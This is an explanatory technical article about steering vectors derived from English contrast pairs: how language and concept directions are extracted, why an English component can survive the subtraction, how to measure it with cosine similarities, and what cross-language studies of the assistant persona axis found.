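# The English component in steering vectors extracted from English contrast pairs

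## What steering vectors and language vectors are

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while the model writes, to bring out a concept or behaviour, such as a more positive tone or a greater readiness to refuse harmful requests. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two older ways of adapting a finished model, fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the parameters set by training, and prompting changes the input. Steering leaves both unchanged and instead changes the numbers the model computes between input and output. Whoever applies it can switch it off at once. Most steering vectors come from English text, but the models they act on write dozens of languages, which raises the question of whether a vector meant to carry only a concept also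 carries some English.

### The residual stream

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "abhorrence", which the Qwen3 models cut into "ab", "hor" and "rence". For every token the model holds a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in OpenAI's GPT-2-XL (2019) and more in most later models. The list begins as a fixed entry for that token and then passes through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an attention step gathers information from the tokens that came before, and a small neural network then processes each token's list on its own. Each step adds its result to the list rather than overwriting it, and the next layer takes the sum as its input. After the last layer the model converts the list at the newest token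 into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A residual stream activation is the list of numbers for one token after one layer. Because each layer updates the list by adding to its values, a researcher can add to them too, and the later layers will process the altered list like any other.

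A list of 1,600 numbers also marks a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction. Steering relies on the finding that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to such directions. Ostermann and colleagues list sentiment, truthfulness, political ideology and language identity as examples. They say the correspondence can be inexact as long as it is stable enough for an intervention to have a predictable effect. They also warn that directions for different concepts can overlap, so that pushing along one also moves others.

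### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the activations on a third. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the difference over hundreds of prompt pairs, which gives a less noisy vector.

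Extracting a steering vector starts with a contrast pair, meaning two texts, or two sets of texts, that differ in one concept and as little else as possible. The two texts in each of Panickssery and colleagues' pairs differ by a single token. Both contain the same multiple-choice question, but one includes the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other includes the letter of the alternative answer. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and a yes counts as corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Laurent and colleagues, who steer sentiment, compare two groups of words as wholes instead of matching individual texts. They use a lexicon in which people rated words for pleasantness from 0 to 1, and take words above 0.8 as positive and those below 0.2 as negative.

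The researcher then runs the model on every text and records the activation at one layer. Somebody has to decide at which token: Panickssery and colleagues read it off at the answer letter, Laurent and colleagues average over all the tokens of a word. What remains is to average each side and subtract:

v = mean(h | concept) − mean(h | no concept)

Here h is the residual stream activation at the chosen layer, and v is the steering vector. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same v, so the formula applies to both matched pairs and unmatched sets.

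An example with invented numbers, in a model whose activations have only three entries, shows the arithmetic for sentiment.

| Text | Side | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The room was lovely | positive | (2, 1, 4) |
| The soup was wonderful | positive | (4, 3, 4) |
| The room was filthy | negative | (−1, −3, 4) |
| The soup was awful | negative | (1, −1, 4) |

The positive texts average (3, 2, 4) and the negative texts average (0, −2, 4), so the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is (3, 4, 0). Its third entry is 0 because that entry is the same in all four texts.

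To steer, the researcher adds the vector to the activations while the model generates text:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 0, 4) becomes (2.5, 2, 4). A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction, here toward complaint. Steering can drastically change what a real model writes. When Turner and colleagues gave a model the opening "I hate you because", it went on to call the other person disgusting. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

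The effects are less dramatic when averaged over many questions. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, gave to the corrigible answer. It was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 when they added the vector and 0.45 when they subtracted it. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, barely changed in the same test, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added.

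The effect of a steering vector also depends on where it is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried all 32 layers of the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effect at layer 13 and its neighbours. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Laurent and colleagues add it only at the newest token, and they use only the entries that best distinguish positive words from negative ones, because adding the whole vector often produced gibberish in their early trials.

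A steering strength is meaningful only for a particular model, layer and vector length. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried strengths of 25 to 100 on Google's Gemma 2 models, which stayed stable even at 100. On Meta's Llama 3.1 models they tried only 1 to 4, and the higher values frequently led to collapse, meaning output that was repetitive, incoherent or empty. They attribute the gap to differences in architecture and to Gemma's larger activations, on which a vector of a given length has a smaller relative effect.

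### The language of a text as a direction

The same applies to language as to sentiment. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the output language of models across 32 languages, includes a test with linear probes, which are classifiers that compare a weighted sum of an activation's entries with a threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes identified a text's language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward.

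Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, computed a vector for each language from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. They averaged a model's activations over all sentences in one language, leaving out the first token of each, and then subtracted the average over the languages:

language vector of l = mean(h | language l) − mean over languages of mean(h | language)

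Since every language contributes the same sentences, their content largely cancels, and what is left is mostly whatever sets language l apart. (Sterz and colleagues call this difference a "language representation" and keep the name "language vector" for the plain average; the more common usage gives the name to the difference.)

Two variants are in use. Cegin and colleagues subtract the average of all the *other* languages and scale the result to length 1. If every language counts equally, their vector points in the same direction as the one in the formula, and before scaling the two differ only by a factor of (N − 1)/N in length, where N is the number of languages. *CLaS-Bench* instead subtracts the average of one other language. Subtracting the English average from the German one, for example, gives the direction from English to German. Subtracting the English language vector from the German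 one gives the same direction, because the average over all languages cancels.

A probe can identify the language from an activation, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses the same direction when it writes. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) reports such an intervention, with a control. Srivastav searched the activations of Qwen 3.5-2B for the direction that best separates English from Chinese, using a statistical method other than the difference of averages, and added it while the model answered English prompts. Without steering, the answers contained no Chinese. With the direction added at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters were Chinese. A random vector of the same size raised the share to only 2.7%, so the switch came from the direction and not just from disturbing the activations. The same method also produced Spanish answers to English prompts. In the smaller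 Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, random vectors also caused some change of language in the late layers.

Language vectors also correct models that answer in the wrong language. Sterz and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions in one language and requested answers in another. Only 33.1% of the lines were in the requested language. Adding the vector for that language and subtracting the vector for the question's language raised the share to 93.7%. In a separate experiment, steering toward the language of the question changed the model's accuracy on a translated knowledge test by no more than 0.4 percentage points. In *CLaS-Bench*, which scores answers for both language and relevance, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 84.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 67.7 for an added instruction such as "Respond in German". But steering scored 8.5 for Tibetan and 15.6 for Maltese, far below the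 instruction's scores for those languages.

All such counts depend on language identification, in which a classifier labels a text with its language. *CLaS-Bench* runs the widely available fastText classifier on whole answers, while Sterz and colleagues classify line by line, which also catches answers that change language halfway. These classifiers detect only the language of a text, not its quality. Srivastav got almost purely Chinese output by steering the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, but steering there tended to end in repetitive loops. *CLaS-Bench* therefore also has a second language model grade whether each answer is relevant to its question, and Srivastav counts repeated phrases.

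### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and summing the products, and the bars mean length. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The sentiment vector (3, 4, 0) and a second vector (0, 4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 16/25, or 0.64. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Srivastav's models, almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so even a modest value can be more than chance.

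High similarities also need a baseline for comparison. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the direction that separates a model's ordinary assistant manner from role-play in each of 31 languages. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, so that figure, rather than 1, is the baseline for the other languages.

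Projection, (h · v) / |v|, measures how far a single activation h extends along a given direction v. In the sentiment example, the activation (1, 0, 4) has a projection of 0.6 on the steering vector before steering and 3.1 afterwards. Srivastav subtracts the average activation, then uses projection to give each activation a one-number language coordinate. Subtracting the projected part from an activation removes its component along that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

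### English texts, many languages

Yoo and colleagues write that researchers' activation directions are "almost always extracted from English", on the assumption that they hold for other languages. According to *CLaS-Bench*, earlier benchmarks for steering concepts also tested models only in English. One practical reason, which Laurent and colleagues describe for sentiment, is that sentences with reliable labels are scarce or nonexistent in most of the world's languages. Models now support many languages besides English, and Qwen3-32B supports more than 100.

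An English-derived vector is one extracted only from English texts. People often apply it when the model should write in another language, called the target language. Both sides of every contrast pair are in English, so the subtraction should in principle remove English from the vector, just as it removed the third entry in the sentiment example. In practice some English may remain, because a model may not represent a concept in English exactly as it does in other languages. What remains is the vector's English component. Adding an English-derived vector to make a model sound more cheerful in Swahili may therefore also push it toward English, which models already tend to fall back on.

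## How English can survive the subtraction

Both sides of an English contrast pair are in English, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of what English contributes to the activations. But some of that contribution can remain, and English can also return after the subtraction, when the model turns a steered activation into words.

### The activation as a sum

A formula borrowed from statistics shows what cancels. It treats an activation as a sum of contributions:

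h(c, g) = m + a_c + b_g + i_{c,g} + noise

Here c is the side of the contrast pair, + for texts with the concept and − for texts without it, and g is the language. The mean activation over both sides and all languages is m. The concept side adds a_c in every language, and the language adds b_g whatever the text is about, so b_en is essentially the language vector of English. The interaction term i_{c,g} is the part of the concept's activation pattern that appears only when a text expresses the concept in a particular language. Noise is whatever is specific to a single text. By convention, a_c averages to zero over the two sides, b_g averages to zero over the languages, and i_{c,g} averages to zero over the sides and over the languages. Without this convention, the terms would not be uniquely determined.

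The English-derived vector is the average on the positive side minus the average on the negative side:

v_en = (m + a_+ + b_en + i_{+,en}) − (m + a_− + b_en + i_{−,en})

v_en = (a_+ − a_−) + (i_{+,en} − i_{−,en})

The overall mean m and the English term b_en cancel. The shared concept difference and the difference between the two interaction terms remain, along with some noise that shrinks as the number of texts grows.

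The same steps with French texts give a native vector of (a_+ − a_−) + (i_{+,fr} − i_{−,fr}), so English and French vectors for the same concept differ only in their interaction terms. Because these terms average to zero over the languages, the average of the vectors from all languages is a_+ − a_−, and subtracting it from v_en leaves the part specific to English. That part depends on which languages are in the average. With only English and French, half of any difference between the two vectors counts as English and the other half as French.

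### Does the sum describe real models?

The formula is a modelling assumption. A transformer could store "book, in German" as one indivisible pattern, with no separate German term to cancel. Earlier work often assumed an even simpler form. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020), a study of an early multilingual model from Google, tried to split each word's activation into perpendicular language and meaning parts, with no interaction term.

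Dumas, Wendler and colleagues tested the idea in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and watching how the output changes. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, each with five example translations of single words and then a word to translate. The donor prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the recipient prompt for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They replaced the activation at the recipient's last token with the one from the donor, one layer at a time.

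When the patch was applied at any layer up to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered "limone", Italian for lemon. After layer 16 it answered "libro", the donor's concept in the donor's language. The output language therefore entered the last token's activation at an earlier layer than the concept, so a patch between those layers changed the language but not the concept.

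To change only the concept, Dumas and colleagues patched the activations at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upward, instead of those at the end of the prompt. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered "book" in Chinese.

These results don't rule out that the model stores "book, in German" as a single unit and knows how to translate that unit into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over several prompts with different input and output languages, and patched in the average. If every activation were bound to its language, the model should not be able to use the average, but the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not from averaging alone. They found the same improvement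 in five other models, including the larger Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B.

In the formula, averaging one concept over several languages keeps m and a_c and largely removes b_g and the interaction term i_{c,g}. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared concept term exists and is enough for translating a word, but it does not show how large i_{c,g} is. The words came from a list of 200 picturable things. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts may behave differently, and they did not test words bound to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the layers at which a patch changed only the language were less distinct, which hints that the computations of language and concept overlap more in these models.

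Other experiments extend the evidence from single words to whole sentences. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples in a translation prompt, either by mixing the output languages or by pairing each sentence with an unrelated one in the right language. They then restored the normal output of one attention head at a time (an attention step consists of many heads working in parallel). The heads that repaired the language were mostly different from those that repaired the meaning. Of the heads in the top 5% for either role in Gemma-3-12B, 13% were in the top 5% for both.

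Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, blended the activations for factual prompts, such as "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch equivalent, in varying proportions. If both activations consist of an "Ottawa" part plus a language part, any blend should still contain all of the "Ottawa" part. Accuracy on the blends generally lay between the accuracies in the two languages. Blending mainly changed the language of the answer, which leaned toward English. In an example from Srivastav, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused a harmful request in Spanish, and after steering along the language direction it refused in English.

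Concept and language are therefore separable enough for the cancellation argument to be a reasonable starting point, but none of these experiments rules out an interaction term between them.

### Wording that belongs to one language

Suppose the concept is joy. English texts may express it with "over the moon", where French texts use "aux anges" (literally "with the angels"). If the activations on joyful English texts contain a pattern tied to the English phrase, the subtraction keeps that pattern because it occurs only on the positive side. Better-matched pairs do not remove it, because the phrase is part of how English expresses joy.

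Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, give a rough idea of how much of a concept can be specific to one language. They studied English, Hebrew and Russian slang in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a set of 131,072. For each language, they listed the 100 features that most often accompany a word in its slang sense rather than its literal one. At layer 20, ten features were on all three lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one. Chance would put fewer than one feature on all three lists. Some of the 210 single-language features may reflect the choice of words rather than the language, since the English set covered 130 slang terms and the Hebrew and Russian sets only 18 and 15.

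Whole steering vectors also show signs of an interaction. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The similarity rose when they added the corresponding language vectors, so part of the difference lay along the language directions. They suggest that topic and language interact. For the assistant persona, Yoo and colleagues could rule out noise as the main cause of the difference between the Swahili and English vectors, because two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886, compared with 0.378 between Swahili and English.

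Estimating the interaction term directly requires separating it from noise, because an average over a finite set of texts will deviate a little from the sum even when there is no interaction. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) does this for a related problem, the representation of words and word classes. It computes the average activation for every combination, subtracts the averages for each word and each class, and treats the remainder as the interaction. To keep noise from inflating the result, it does this separately on two halves of the data and takes the dot product of the two estimates. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so its products tend to cancel, while a real interaction is the same in both halves and remains. Applying the method to steering would require contrast pairs in several languages, which people who use English-derived vectors usually lack.

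### Sides that are not equally English

The cancellation also requires English to contribute the same amount on both sides, but some English texts are more distinctively English than others. A sentence full of foreign names, numbers or program code is probably less distinctive than a sentence of colloquial dialogue. Many words are not distinctive at all. Of the 75 English words that Schut and colleagues compiled, 14 are spelled the same in Dutch, including "water" and "taxi", while "gobbledygook" is clearly English.

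If English contributes s_+ times b_en on the positive side and s_− times b_en on the negative side, subtraction leaves

(s_+ − s_−) b_en

Even a small imbalance can matter. If b_en is ten times as long as the concept difference, a 10% imbalance leaves an English part as long as the concept difference. In the formula for h(c, g), this leftover can only appear in the interaction term. Unlike a true interaction, it comes from the choice of texts, so a better choice can remove it.

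Register is an obvious source of imbalance. Kialy and colleagues used the same word on both sides, such as "fire" in "That movie was straight fire" and in a sentence about a big fire in London 300 years ago. This controls for the word, but they note that the sentences can still differ in topic, emotion and social stance. A vector for informality computed from English alone could therefore include whatever distinguishes chatty English from the English of a history book.

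An uneven choice of texts can badly contaminate a steering vector, as an experiment with topic in place of language shows. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, by subtracting the mean of all the concept classes from the mean of the target concept. They did this once with a natural mixture of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single topic group. With the skewed examples, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the benchmark score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which confirms that the contamination caused the loss. The skew was deliberate and extreme. The two sides of a careful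 set of English pairs will differ far less in how English they are, but any difference that remains can contaminate the vector in the same way.

### Vectors without a matching negative side

Some concepts have no natural opposite. For "thermodynamics", for example, Schut and colleagues used a general set of sentences as the negative side. As long as such a set is in the same language as the positive texts, b_en still cancels. The subtraction leaves every other difference between sentences about thermodynamics and general ones, including any difference in how English they are.

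English survives whole if there is no negative side at all. The vector is then just the average over the positive texts:

mean h(+, en) = m + a_+ + b_en + i_{+,en}

Adding this vector to a French activation adds all of b_en along with the concept. Sterz and colleagues had to subtract the average over the languages to remove the content from their language vectors. Someone who wants only the concept likewise has to subtract the language.

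Using negative texts in another language is just as bad. If the positive texts are English and the negative ones French, the subtraction leaves b_en − b_fr, the direction from French to English. The remainder is proportional to the share of mismatched texts, so if a fifth of the negative texts are French and the rest English, 0.2 × (b_en − b_fr) survives. This can happen by accident when somebody takes the negative texts from a general web collection without checking their language.

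### English from the later layers

A vector that contains only the shared concept difference could still lead to English output because of what the model does after the point of steering. Schut and colleagues examined this with the logit lens, which skips a model's remaining layers and converts an earlier layer's activation directly into words. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat with "eau", "lac" and "soleil", the logit lens gave "water", "lake" and "sun" in the middle layers. Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not pass through English. Over 720 generated sentences per model, the share of Mandarin words that first appeared in English ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, trained mainly on English.

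If the later layers normally turn an English-leaning concept into a French word, strong steering toward the concept may be more than they can convert, and the English word may come out instead. The results of Kialy and colleagues fit this account. Features they found from Hebrew or Russian slang alone, some with no connection to English slang in the data, often corresponded to English words when they applied the model's final conversion. When they steered with the average direction of the ten features shared by all three languages, about 10% of completions switched out of the prompt's language, mostly into English, and switching was more common at high strengths. English was one of the languages behind this vector, so some English may have entered it during extraction, but that cannot explain why the Hebrew and Russian features lean English.

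Srivastav found a similar tendency by deleting the language direction from the activations of Qwen 3.5-2B while it answered Chinese prompts. Deleting it in early and middle layers changed nothing, and 89.0% of the characters were still Chinese. Deleting it at the last layer cut that share to 17.6%, and the rest was mostly English. Without a signal for Chinese in the last layer, the model defaults to English.

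The later layers process any strong push on a concept in this way, whatever the language of the contrast pairs. A native vector could also cause drift to English, so the drift doesn't prove that a vector has an English component.

### A worked example

An invented model with three entries per activation shows how the English left after the subtraction behaves. The first entry represents the concept, such as joy. The second represents language, with positive values for English and negative values for French. The third represents wording that only English uses. The joyful English texts average (3, 2.5, 1), and the neutral English texts average (1, 2, 0).

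v = (3, 2.5, 1) − (1, 2, 0) = (2, 0.5, 1)

The 2 in v represents the concept. The 0.5 remains because the joyful texts are slightly more English than the neutral ones, and the 1 comes from the joyful texts' English-only wording. If joyful French texts average (3, −2, 0) and neutral French texts average (1, −2, 0), the native French vector is (2, 0, 0), so the 0.5 and the 1 in v reflect English.

The cosine similarity between v and the language axis is 0.5 / √5.25, or 0.22, so most people would call v nearly perpendicular to language. Suppose the model writes French when the second entry of its activation is below 0 and English when it is above 0. Real models have similar borders. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) reports classifiers that tell English from Chinese, Spanish, Russian or Hindi with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00, using the last layer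 of a Qwen and a Llama model. The table shows the effect of adding v to a French activation of (2, −2, 0), which is halfway between the neutral and the joyful French texts.

| Steering strength | Steered activation | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −2, 0) | French |
| 0.5 | (3, −1.75, 0.5) | French |
| 2 | (6, −1, 2) | French |
| 4 | (10, 0, 4) | on the border |
| 5 | (12, 0.5, 5) | English |

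At a strength of 0.5, the activation already has as much joy as the average joyful text, and its language has barely shifted. The language shift becomes a problem at a strength of 4. A strength of 1 moves the average neutral text to the average joyful one, but people do use higher strengths. Schut and colleagues found that 5 worked best for their topic vectors.

Removing the language axis from v, one of the remedies discussed later, gives (2, 0, 1). At a strength of 4, the steered activation is (10, −2, 4). The text stays French at any strength, but the third entry is now 4, whereas it is 0 in all ordinary French text. In practice, the model might translate English idioms literally into French, or simply write clumsy French. This need not happen with every vector. Kialy and colleagues' three-language vector produced slang native to each language, such as the Russian for "a blast", rather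 than translations from English.

### The strength at which the language changes

The border in the example lies at a strength of 4 because the French activation is 2 away from it and each unit of strength moves the activation by 0.5. The general formula uses Srivastav's language coordinate, z(h) = (h − μ) · d, where μ is the average activation and d is the language axis, scaled to length 1 and pointing toward English. Adding αv changes the coordinate by a fixed amount per unit of strength:

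z(h + αv) = z(h) + α (v · d)

If the border lies at z = τ, the activation reaches it when

α = (τ − z(h)) / (v · d)

or, in words, when the strength equals the distance to the border divided by the dot product of the steering vector and the language axis. If the dot product is 0, the activation never gets there. If it is negative, steering pushes the text further from English. Subtracting a vector with an English component has the same effect, so the same vector may cause drift to English when it makes a model more joyful and none when it makes it gloomier.

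The dot product is the length of v times its cosine similarity with the axis, so with a small cosine the activation still crosses the border, but at a higher strength. With a cosine of 0.05 instead of 0.22 and the same length, the French activation in the example would reach the border at a strength of about 17. If v were also ten times as long, it would reach the border at 1.7. A small cosine is therefore not enough to conclude that a vector is harmless at high strength, because that also depends on the vector's length, the strength and the distance to the border.

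Distance to the border also varies from token to token. A French activation at −1, perhaps at a name or a borrowed word, would cross at a strength of 2 while most of the text stayed on the French side. One English word can be enough to start a longer switch, because the model then continues a text that is partly English. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* gives an example of a mid-sentence switch, in which deliberate steering toward English made a model continue a Spanish phrase with "de that I had the opportunity".

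Srivastav's control agrees with the formula's main prediction, that movement along the language axis matters and length alone does not. When Srivastav steered Chinese answers toward English with the language direction, 0.1% of the characters were still Chinese. With a random vector of the same length, almost perpendicular to the axis, 86.6% were.

The formula is only an approximation. It assumes that the border is a fixed value at the layer where steering takes place, but later layers transform the activation further, and Srivastav found that Qwen moved from Chinese to English much more easily than from English to Chinese. The ordinary cosine may also be the wrong measure of independence. According to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), concepts that can vary independently correspond to roughly perpendicular directions only under a suitable inner product, which need not be the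 ordinary dot product.

A vector can also damage the text without moving it toward English. Laurent and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw in low-resource languages to the size of the English vectors, which overwhelmed the more compact representations of those languages. A vector perpendicular to every language direction could do the same if it were long enough.

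## How much English the vectors contain

Researchers can look for an English component without steering the model, using either of two cosine similarities. The first compares the English-derived vector with a vector for the same concept extracted from another language, and the second compares it with a language vector. Comparisons between languages have found large differences for the assistant persona, the model's ordinary helpful manner, while comparisons with language vectors have found almost no overlap for two other behaviours. These findings can both be true because the two cosines depend on different parts of the English component.

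### Two cosines

The cross-language cosine, between an English-derived vector and a native one, falls when either vector contains interaction terms that are large compared with the shared concept difference. In the invented example with joyful texts, the English vector was (2, 0.5, 1) and the native French vector was (2, 0, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.87. Suppose joyful French texts also have wording of their own, which adds a fourth entry and makes the native vector (2, 0, 0, 2). The English vector, now (2, 0.5, 1, 0), contains no more English than before, but the cosine drops to 0.62.

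The language-axis cosine is the cosine between a concept vector and a language vector, so it does not depend on the native vector. In the example it was 0.22, which means that about 5% (0.22²) of the English vector's squared length lies along the language axis. The English-only wording in the third entry brings the English share to 24%, but the language-axis cosine does not measure that wording. A vector with a cosine near zero therefore barely pushes along the language axis, at least at moderate strengths, but it may still contain English wording.

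### Chance and noise

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this by scaling both vectors to length 1 and rotating the space until one of them points along the first axis. This leaves the angle between them unchanged, and the cosine is then the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's entries sum to 1 and all have the same average because its direction is random, so each averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is the square root of 1/d.

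The cosine similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B, which *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists as having 4,096 dimensions, and 0.014 for Qwen3-32B, which has 5,120. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine similarity within two standard deviations of 0.

Real vectors easily exceed this level because they often share something besides the concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, compared emotion directions from the same ten speakers with directions from separate groups of speakers. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices. With separate speakers, "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other and nearly as high a cosine, 0.60, with "surprise". Vectors in different languages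 usually come from translations of the same prompts, and quirks of those prompts could raise their cosines in the same way.

Noise has the opposite effect. If an extracted vector is the true vector v plus noise e, two separate extractions have a dot product of about |v|², because the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. Each extraction has a squared length of about |v|² + |e|². The cosine between them is therefore about

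r = |v|² / (|v|² + |e|²)

which is the reliability of the extraction. The same reasoning for two different vectors gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ r₂)

so dividing the observed cosine by √(r₁ r₂) corrects for the noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction for ordinary correlations in 1904.

How reliable a vector is depends on the number of texts and on how far apart the two sides are. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the agreement between two vectors from separate halves of the same data:

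expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4d / (nρ²))

Here n is the number of texts per side, and ρ is the distance between the two sides' averages divided by the typical spread of a single entry. For refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, ρ ranged from 33 to 61 across layers, and the agreement between the two halves ranged from 0.978 to 0.994. With 20 prompts per side, the formula gives an agreement of 0.78 to 0.92. An English-derived vector and a native vector from such small sets could look quite different even if the model represented the concept identically in both languages.

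Applied to the Swahili and English assistant axes, with the agreement between repeated extractions as the reliabilities, the correction gives

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Noise explains very little of the gap between the cosine similarity and 1. The corrected value is about 29 times the chance level, so the two axes are clearly related, but only about 17% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

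The correction assumes that the noise averages out and that the errors in the two vectors are unrelated. A mistranslated question that appears in both Swahili runs shifts both in the same way, so it raises their agreement and the correction doesn't remove its effect. The formula also fails for unreliable vectors. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two scores for the difficulty of training images and got correlations above 1, which are impossible, in 70 of 100 image classes because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero. A weak native vector would cause the same problem. With an observed cosine of 0.10, an English reliability of 0.97 and a native reliability of 0.01, the corrected cosine is 1.02. Li and Ni correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and they then divide by the upper ends of the confidence intervals.

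### The assistant axis in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues extracted the assistant axis separately in each language. They used 30 roles, such as alien, hacker and parent, and 50 questions, such as "What advice would you give to your younger self?", all translated from English by GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-32B answered the questions in each role and again without any role. A second model judged how fully each answer stayed in character, and they kept only the answers with the top score. The axis is the average activation over the ordinary answers minus the average over the role-played ones, at layer 32, the middle of the model. This was a smaller version of the method Christina Lu and colleagues had used in English. The English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with theirs, about the same as between two runs of the smaller version.

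The cosines to the English axis averaged 0.743 over the 30 other languages. They correlated (0.774) with a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web that Yoo and colleagues used as a stand-in for the amount of training text. The length of the axis correlated more strongly with web share (0.904), so the model separates its ordinary manner from role-play less sharply in languages with a smaller share. The table gives averages for three groups of languages, along with the cosines from a second extraction recipe, which contrasts the assistant with only five of the most distant roles.

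| Share of web pages | Languages | Cosine to the English axis | Cosine with the second recipe | Answers fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68% |
| under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 0.713 | 38% |

The order of the groups is the same with both recipes, but the size of the gap depends on how one extracts the vector.

Yoo and colleagues tested several other explanations. The axes for rare languages rest on fewer answers, because fewer stayed in character, but using all answers left the correlation with web share at 0.774. Answer length could matter because an average over few tokens is noisier, and *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that this lowers cosines regardless of content. But when Yoo and colleagues cut every answer to 96 tokens, the activations on ordinary answers showed the same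 pattern. Closeness of vocabulary to English had no significant effect after accounting for web share. The tokenizer splits rare languages into more and shorter pieces, and this still predicted a lower cosine after the same adjustment, so some of the gap may come from tokenization rather than the persona. The correlation with web share also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482).

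The non-English axes also differ from one another. Excluding Chinese, which is a special case, the 29 non-English axes had an average cosine of 0.785 with each other and about 0.75 with English, so English is only slightly further from them than they are from each other.

These averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the English axis is specific to English. The estimate assumes that each axis, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part shared by all languages and a part of its own, and that the separate parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between two axes is then the product of the lengths of their shared parts. The average cosine of 0.785 among the 29 languages implies that each shared part has a length of about √0.785, or 0.89. Since the English axis has an average cosine of 0.75 with the others, its shared part has a length of about 0.75 / 0.89,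 or 0.84. Squaring this gives 71%, so about 29% of the squared length of the English axis is specific to English, including some 3% that is noise. The estimate is crude, since some languages, such as Spanish and Italian, probably share more with each other than with Thai. The 29% also includes everything particular to the English answers, such as a different idea of how an assistant behaves.

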